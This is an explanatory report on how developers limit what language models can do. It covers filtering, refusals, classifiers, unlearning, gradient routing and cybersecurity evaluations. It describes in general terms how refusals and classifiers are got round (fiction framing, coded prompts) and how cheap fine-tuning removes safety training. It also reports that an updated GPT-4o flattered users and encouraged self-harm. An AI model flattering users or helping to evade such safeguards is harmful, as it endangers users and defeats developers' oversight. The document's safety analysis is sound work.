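# Governing what language models are capable of during training and evaluation

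## What does it mean to limit what a language model can do?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The most capable models write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decide much of what a model will be able to do before the public sees it. They choose the text it learns from and the skills they improve afterwards. They may also train it to refuse some requests, add filters around it, or decide not to release it. All of these measures are described as limiting what a model can do, but they change different things, and some are far easier to undo than others.

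As a harmless example, suppose a company wants to sell a general-purpose assistant that gives no help with chess, because players have used earlier assistants to cheat in online tournaments. In a similar case, Facebook researchers withheld the model behind Pluribus, their superhuman poker program, reportedly because online players could have used it to cheat. Toby Shevlane describes this decision in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. The chess company can act at several points over months of development.

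### From corpus to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages that overlap in practice, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. In the first stage, developers and hired data workers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The developer decides what to keep, so our company could delete every game record and opening manual at this point. Developers call this step data filtering.

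Pretraining comes next. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of text, and the training software adjusts its weights after each error. Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model, and together they hold what it has learned. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which the developer sometimes rents from a computing provider. The developer sets the size of the run, but nobody chooses the resulting skills individually. If the corpus contained chess books, the base model will probably be able to play some chess, whether or not anyone wanted that.

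Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Staff train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct proof. The developer decides which behavior to reward, and human raters often supply the judgments. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to acquire language capabilities, then gave it substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant with the values set out in a company document. At this stage, our company could train the model to decline chess questions, or it could reward won games until the model played well. Post-training can also improve capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent capability gains to it and to extra computation at the time of use.

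Developers then test the model internally, though they can start before training ends. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) urged developers to test smaller models before a large training run, repeat the tests during the run, and delay or pause it if the results were bad enough. The developer's staff do most of this work, sometimes with invited outsiders. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers tried only once, so they vary the prompts, add tools and try repeatedly, which is known as elicitation. Many developers publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, compares the model with one already on sale and judges Opus 5 no more capable overall.

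Company leaders then decide whether to release the model to everyone, to a few vetted customers, or to nobody. They often do this by comparing the results with capability thresholds that they set in advance. To deploy the model, engineers build it into a product with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter on inputs and outputs. Other people then make decisions too, as business customers build their own products on the model and users find skills that the testers missed. Until release, though, the developer makes nearly every decision. Shevlane and colleagues thought that in a mature system a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

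### Missing, refused or blocked

Suppose the company builds three versions of its assistant, and a user asks each for the best move in a difficult chess position. None of them provides a good move, but the reasons differ. The first learned from a corpus without chess, and it replies with an illegal move. The second learned chess in pretraining but politely declines, as it was trained to do in post-training. The third would answer, but a classifier (a separate program that sorts messages by subject) detects the chess notation and blocks the request.

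A persistent user might try to get around the trained refusal by asking for a short story in which a grandmaster explains her move, or around the classifier by describing the board in an improvised code. If either trick works, he gets expert advice, because the model already had the skill. No wording will get a strong move from a model that never learned to play. Researchers define a capability as what a model can do when someone tries competently to make it do so, whether or not it normally would. By that definition, only the version trained without chess data has a limited capability. The refusal changes the model's propensity, which is its tendency to use a skill, and Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing propensity and capability separately. The classifier is a safeguard that doesn't change the model itself.

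In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software. According to Anthropic, both have "the same underlying model weights", but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when its safety classifiers are not triggered, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model, when they are. A tester who saw only Fable 5's cybersecurity scores would therefore badly underrate the underlying model. Claude Opus 5, released in July, is weaker at attacking computer systems for a different reason. In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid certain training.

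A model that lacks a skill may still manage the task with more computation or better tools. The chess-free model may play respectably if it has a rulebook and a long time to think, or if it can call an ordinary chess engine. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" because they come from outside the base model. The main kinds they describe are extra computation when the model runs, software and tools built around it, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. One example they give is Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Developers try to anticipate such additions when they test a model, but they cannot try them all. A finding that a model lacks a skill therefore holds for the tools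 and effort the testers used, and may not hold for someone who has better tools or puts in more effort.

### When the weights leave the company

Most of the leading companies' models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. (These are not necessarily open source, a term that usually implies that the training code and data are public too.) The three chess assistants fare very differently once their weights are public.

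Anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run the classifier, which is a separate program. Removing the trained refusal takes a little work, because the model has to be trained further on examples in which it answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues managed a similar reversal with about a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues removed such protections from a closed model through the retraining service that its developer sold to customers. The developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw that service, but no one can recall a model that has already been downloaded.

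The version that never learned chess takes the longest to retrain, because someone has to teach it the game. This is not a great obstacle for chess, since many game records are freely available, but it could be a serious one where the teaching material is scarce or secret. Even so, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concede in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough retraining on enough data can undo the protections of any model. They think the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently burdensome.

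A developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month according to Casper and colleagues. They also point out that openness spreads power more widely and lets independent researchers study models close to the frontier, as many did with DeepSeek's R1. For a model too weak to be dangerous, those benefits may well outweigh the risk.

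If someone stole a closed model's weights, the model would be in the same position as an open one, though no one had judged it safe to publish. A company that relies on refusals and classifiers therefore also relies on its security. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but add that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Even if the weights are secure, keeping a model closed delays access to its capabilities only briefly if others soon publish similar models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the lag at "only several months".

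### Skills with two uses

A missing skill is much harder to restore than a blocked one, but leaving out every dangerous skill would also make a model less useful, because the same skill often has both good and bad uses. For example, a chess coach and a chess cheat both want an assistant to suggest a strong move and explain it, and a model that can't play chess can't help either of them.

This problem is acute in software security, where a program that finds flaws in code helps both the attacker who wants to break in and the owner who wants to repair the flaws first. Shevlane and colleagues begin their description of "cyber-offense" with discovering vulnerabilities, which is also where defenders begin. Restrictions on harmful uses can therefore slow defensive work, a difficulty that the legal blog Inside Privacy highlighted from the 2026 safety report. Casper and colleagues consider it an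 open question whether developers can filter out the offensive skills and keep the rest.

In biology, knowledge that helps a researcher understand a disease may also help someone who wants to spread it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a cautious safeguard sends Fable 5 users to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions. Many of those users presumably have ordinary reasons to ask.

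The best argument for safeguards, fragile as they are, is that a developer can lift them for some users and keep them for others. It can remove a classifier for a hospital or a security team, for example, but it can't give them a skill the model never acquired. This flexibility lasts only as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. Anthropic has built its releases on it. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards. The result was Fable 5. Anthropic repeated the two-version arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for that pair again names biology and cybersecurity as the "high-risk, dual-use domains".

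### From GPT-2 to tests for named skills

The practice of withholding a model because of its capabilities is recent. In an early and much-discussed case, OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write unusually coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, and said that it would publish only a much smaller version. In May, OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and said it would publish larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each. It released a model with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

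The decision was informal. OpenAI staff told Shevlane that colleagues had tried out the model, generated fake news about Brexit and grown uneasy. Some people advised against releasing it before the American elections of November 2018. The staff also wanted to set an example while the stakes were low. Critics replied that GPT-2 was a small step beyond published work and that others could build their own. Others did, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Two graduate students at Brown University did it with donated Google computing, and one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. Several other companies followed OpenAI's lead and held back their own models, so the experiment did cause some delay.

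No one can say whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI used model size as a rough proxy for danger and watched what happened, but it had not set a test in advance that could distinguish between these explanations.

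Four years later Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, made a more definite proposal that listed nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test for, including cyber-offense, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself beyond its developer's control. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful ends of its own. Under this assumption, a model's refusals do not lower the estimate of what it could do, though strong protections may still justify releasing it.

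Tests of this kind give outsiders something specific to ask about, and three governance tools have developed around them. Auditor access lets people outside the company examine a model, or the records and staff behind it, to check the developer's claims. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) advocates such access. Compute controls regulate the chips and computing power used in training, through export restrictions or rules that apply only to very large training runs. Testing requirements, set by law or by a company's own published promises, commit developers to look for dangerous skills and report what they find.

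## How can a dangerous skill be kept out of a model during training?

Hazardous biology is harder to separate from a training corpus than chess games, whose records a simple program can recognize. It appears in journal articles, textbooks and news reports, often beside material that a medical assistant needs. A developer can delete such text before pretraining, control how the model learns from it during pretraining, or try to erase the knowledge from the finished model. These approaches differ in how much useful knowledge they destroy and how much work it takes to restore the dangerous knowledge.

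Researchers rarely test these methods on dangerous material. They choose a harmless stand-in, such as medicine or Wikipedia's biology articles, and try to produce a model that is bad at that subject and good at everything else. They usually measure success by loss, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They measure the amount of training text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

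### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. It is cheaper than repeating pretraining because a developer can start from an existing model. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts text on the unwanted subject less well. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, trains the signals inside the model toward a random pattern when the model processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps them much the same for other text. Circuit breaking, also from 2024, scrambles the signals in a similar way.

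Several research groups soon found these methods fragile. Brief fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) brought the knowledge back, sometimes even when the examples were unrelated to the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. If that is right, an attacker can recover the capabilities just by removing the wrapper.

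Newer unlearning methods have not done much better. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied a 2025 unlearning technique to a model with 800 million weights, then reversed most of the effect by fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens from each erased subject. Researchers now use unlearning mainly as a baseline for judging methods that stop a model from learning the subject in the first place, though it may still be useful as a second safeguard alongside them.

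### Filtering the corpus

To filter a corpus, a developer decides what counts as hazardous, collects examples of hazardous and harmless documents, and trains a classifier on them. The developer uses the classifier to score every document in the corpus, deletes those above a chosen score, replaces them with other text to keep the amount of training the same, and pretrains a model from scratch. To find out whether the filter worked, the developer also needs an otherwise identical model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus.

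Hazardous documents are rare, so most of what even an accurate filter removes is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 950 hazardous documents and leaves 50, but it also removes 19,980 harmless ones. About 95% of the 20,930 documents removed are therefore harmless. These losses are unlikely to be spread evenly across the corpus. Many of the wrongly flagged documents will cover subjects close to those of the hazardous ones, such as papers on vaccines. If the engineers lower the threshold to catch some of the remaining 50, they will probably lose more of those papers.

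The classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* project had a milder version of this problem. When it was set to catch 98% of the target documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained on 550 billion tokens. They tried to filter out biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Another language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, producing a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to the *Deep Ignorance* blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute. Software then searched the corpus for documents with at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter deleted them all, removing 8.42% of the documents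 in the main training stage. A less strict version passed flagged documents from the final, more scientific stage to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The team first had to fix the test, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The team saw no loss in the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

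In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers chose a much smaller fine-tuned model. In a "medium" sized model, filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above guessing, so the experiment gives little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

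One of Anthropic's filters, which used Sonnet to double-check a smaller model's decisions, backfired. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents they had generated to compare the classifiers did not resemble real web pages. Apparently a filter can look excellent in advance and still fail, and researchers only find out after they have trained a model.

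Filters on models that companies have released are harder to judge. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite a later test in which that filtering proved ineffective. They cannot compare the filtering precisely with the successful experiments, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, covers filtering in one paragraph. It lists filters for personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

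### Filtering word by word

Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A news report about a war may contain two sentences on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored individual tokens instead. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In the stronger of their two versions, software replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never learns to predict the original token.

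Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, aiming to remove knowledge of medicine while preserving knowledge of biology. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Models filtered either way scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology but did not noticeably reduce knowledge of other subjects.

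A developer would prefer the model to decline rather than give an answer like that. Some earlier studies of offensive language suggested that a model needs exposure to bad material to refuse it reliably. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while still answering the others. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

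Token filtering still depends on good labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by using a larger model and setting the threshold to remove more tokens, but removing more tokens also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

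### Confining a subject to weights that developers can delete

When a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. An alternative to filtering, called gradient routing, is to let the model learn the subject but steer what it learns into a small set of weights that the developer can later remove. A gradient is the list of changes, one for each weight, that would reduce the model's latest error. In normal training, the software applies the whole list.

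In the version by Shilov and colleagues, selective gradient masking, the developer reserves a few percent of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on the label of each document:

- If the document is about the unwanted subject, the software calculates all the changes but applies only those to the reserved weights.
- If the document is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
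- If the label is missing or doubtful, training proceeds as usual and any weight may change.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

The benefit comes from unlabeled documents. Once the reserved weights have specialized in biology, an unlabeled biology article mostly changes those weights anyway. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

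A more realistic test used a masked model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. It was compared with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

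Roland and colleagues extended the idea so that one model can serve different kinds of customers. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always trains the virology module but trains the shared core only part of the time. The developer can switch any module on or off when the model is in use, so a vaccine laboratory could have access to the virology module while the public does not. With filtering alone, the developer would have to pretrain a separate model for each kind of customer.

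The team tested GRAM on models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. One GRAM model came close to matching five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. It did better than filtering when half the labels were missing. With the modules off, it predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered models. Even at 60%, the model keeps a lot of ability. Roland and colleagues think that small models owe much of their performance on any subject to general knowledge of language, which no method of this kind removes.

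A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM in most of the tests. It trains a model without the sensitive subjects and then trains a small add-on for each one. However, the add-ons interfered with each other when several were active at once, while GRAM's modules did not. Roland and colleagues concede that GRAM would be complicated to introduce in a commercial system, and they don't know whether post-training would blur the separation. A developer can delete the modules before publishing a model's weights, but someone who stole the complete model from the developer's servers would get the modules too.

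### Training against a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with the old technique of gradient ascent. They rank documents by medical content and remove the highest-scoring ones, up to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they take one step in the opposite direction on the most medical quarter of the removed text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it.

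Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage its other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that during pretraining, the ordinary steps keep supporting useful predictions in other areas. The training software also has to keep separate running records for the ascent steps and the ordinary steps. When the two shared a record, the damage spread heavily into biology, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of the extra medical loss within the first few steps.

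The experiments used models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. Each was then fine-tuned on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest models needed 0.10 million tokens to do this after filtering alone and 2.09 million after DETER, just over 20 times as many. At the smallest size, DETER only tripled the number. The harm to other subjects was modest. On biology questions, loss on the correct answers was higher than in the unfiltered model by 0.59 after DETER and 0.44 after filtering alone. On medical questions, it was higher by 4.09 after DETER and 1.27 after filtering alone.

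However, DETER makes labeling errors more harmful. If a filter wrongly removes a paper on vaccines, the model doesn't learn from it, but if the same paper ends up in the material for the reverse steps, the model is trained to perform badly on it.

### How much does it cost to undo?

Resistance to fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models and stolen ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given earlier protections after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

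Token counts from *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* can't be compared directly. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to fine-tuning in hundreds of millions of tokens and *DETER* in single-digit millions, but the models differ in size, and O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to test questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical papers. Ratios within a study are more informative, so the table gives the fine-tuning needed to catch up with an unfiltered model as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering.

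| Study and largest model | Unlearning | Document filtering | Token filtering | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | 0.15 | 1 | not tested | 1.1 (selective masking) |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | 0.7 | 1 | about 9 | none |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | 1.5 (added to filtering) | 1 | 2.2 | 20 (DETER) |

Unlearning on its own did worse than filtering in both studies that tried it. The advantage of token filtering is less certain, since it was about ninefold in one study and about twofold in the other. Glarou and Jaggi removed a different share of the text and used a smaller model, which may explain the difference.

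All these barriers are low in absolute terms. DETER's 2.09 million tokens amount to 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost in dollars. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and developers commonly release them openly. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. Using the same approach, the team estimated that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100.

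Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing costs little, but argue that getting the data will be the main obstacle. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 preparing the documents and test questions that O'Brien's team used, and truly dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise. The argument is weaker where the developer filtered the text out of a public web corpus, because anyone who can identify the removed pages can still find them online. The most convenient source would be the developer's own collection of removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution, which also makes it harder to prove to outsiders which data a model was trained on.

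### Will it work on larger models?

The models in these experiments are small by commercial standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and most of the other experiments used models several times smaller than those. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering worked better on larger models, as measured by the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

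That trend is encouraging, but filtered models can still improve as they get larger. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the gap grows because unfiltered models improve faster. Between their smallest and largest models, the filtered version gained 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. If a developer's safety policy sets a fixed threshold for dangerous skill, a sufficiently large filtered model might eventually reach it.

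The documents that a filter misses could also matter more in larger models, which tend to learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research showing that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. The 50 hazardous documents left in the invented corpus might be enough to influence a very large model, even if a small one would learn little from them. Rathi and Radford raise the same possibility and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

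Such tests are expensive, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names cost, errors and slow feedback as the main difficulties of research on pretraining data. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, when fixing the problem means starting again.

### What a model can look up or work out

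A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given passages containing the answers. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passages, so it complements filtering here, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could often run the same search without the model, in which case the model adds little danger. This argument is persuasive for single facts but less so for a long project, where the model might help by connecting many documents that the user could find but not understand.

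For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A developer could filter a sensitive subject out of the weights and keep a database on it that trusted customers' assistants could consult. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous request, which would give monitoring software more to detect.

Some behavior doesn't depend on particular facts. Studies found that models trained on data filtered for toxic language were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but does little against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The evidence so far mostly fits that view, though Casper and colleagues mention a case where filtering failed on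 a narrow scientific topic.

Skills that grow out of general ability are the hardest to keep out. A classifier detects text about a subject, but text on other subjects may also contribute to the skill. GPT-2 learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English web pages. More recent experiments suggest that models can piece together knowledge that no single document contains, and Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that passed a filter. This problem seems especially likely in software security, because attack and defense draw on the same general understanding of code.

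Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among GRAM's removable subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into a computer. Anthropic avoided part of this difficulty when it left some cybersecurity training out of Claude Opus 5, because it withheld practice at the skill rather than facts about it.

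## What have companies held back in training, and what did it cost?

Anthropic has described two commercial models whose skill at attacking computers it tried to limit in training, or at least chose not to build up. The first was Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026 after restricting the stronger Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skills were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means lowering them while leaving other skills alone. Those efforts could have included filtering, unlearning or simply less practice.

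The effect, if there was one, seems modest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), judged the model better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in general but similar at cybersecurity. If general progress usually makes a model better at hacking, a flat result could mean the efforts worked. It could also mean there was little progress between the two versions. Distinguishing these explanations would require a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts.

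Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Opus 5 in July. It says it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill the model has there probably comes from general improvement. Leaving out practice tasks is much easier than removing knowledge from the training data, because the developer doesn't need to find and label every relevant document. But the model still learns to write and debug code, and its pretraining data presumably still includes text about security.

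### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A flaw in a program may first appear as a crash. A defender can repair the flaw at that point, but an attacker usually has to write an exploit that uses it to take control of the program. Anthropic tested how well Opus 5 could find flaws and write exploits with its safeguards switched off, and compared it with the older Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for this work at the time.

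The company's OSS-Fuzz test has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets a starting point and no hints about where a flaw might be, and scores run from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for full control. In the Firefox 147 test, the model gets crashes that an earlier model found in the browser, and has to produce an exploit that can read a secret and copy it elsewhere. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the model gets the patch for each one. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates whole operations on a network with monitoring software and simulated employees.

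| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it gained full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average share of challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

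Opus 5 closed nearly all of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and about 30% to 75% of it on the other measures. It is therefore much better at attacks than Opus 4.8 but still well short of Mythos 5.

There is less evidence about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Anthropic also cites the Firefox test, where Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But that test supplies the crashes, and a partial score means the model gained control of a processor register, which is an early stage of exploitation rather than of finding flaws. The comparison therefore rests mainly on OSS-Fuzz, where both models score about 80% and may have reached the practical limit of the test.

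The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, in findings that Anthropic reprints. It had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks. On a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defenses, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it was less consistent than Mythos 5 in the later stages. Neither model completed the attack on an industrial control system, but Opus 5 completed more steps on average. The institute concluded that the two models were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had initial access.

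These simulations have no active defenders, and they contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker may not need to write difficult exploits to get through, which could explain why Opus 5 did so well there. But many real networks have the same weaknesses, so a model that is weaker at writing exploits could still seriously threaten them.

### Did leaving out the practice matter?

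Opus 5 found flaws in about twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8, though it was not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks. This is probably because better general coding ability also makes a model better at finding security flaws. Finding a security flaw and fixing an ordinary bug both require a model to follow what a program does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended.

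Anthropic also asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models dedicated to proteins, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task.

The word "deliberately" leaves some room for other explanations. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models, and some of that data may have helped it learn security skills. But whether the skill came from general ability or from stray examples hardly matters to anyone hoping to keep it out of a model, because leaving out deliberate practice did not prevent it.

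The omission may have made Opus 5 worse at writing exploits, but this is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 on many other tests, including tests of AI research, so its larger deficit in writing exploits needs explaining. Mowshowitz attributes part of that deficit to the avoided training, but other differences between the two models could also have contributed.

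Anthropic has not published a version of Opus 5 trained on cybersecurity tasks for comparison, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of leaving those tasks out. The researchers who tested data filtering did publish a matching model. The missing training probably belonged to post-training, in which case Anthropic could make the comparison without repeating pretraining.

Because Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic supplemented the omission with nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards for ordinary users as it had put on Claude Fable 5.

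### One model with two sets of safeguards

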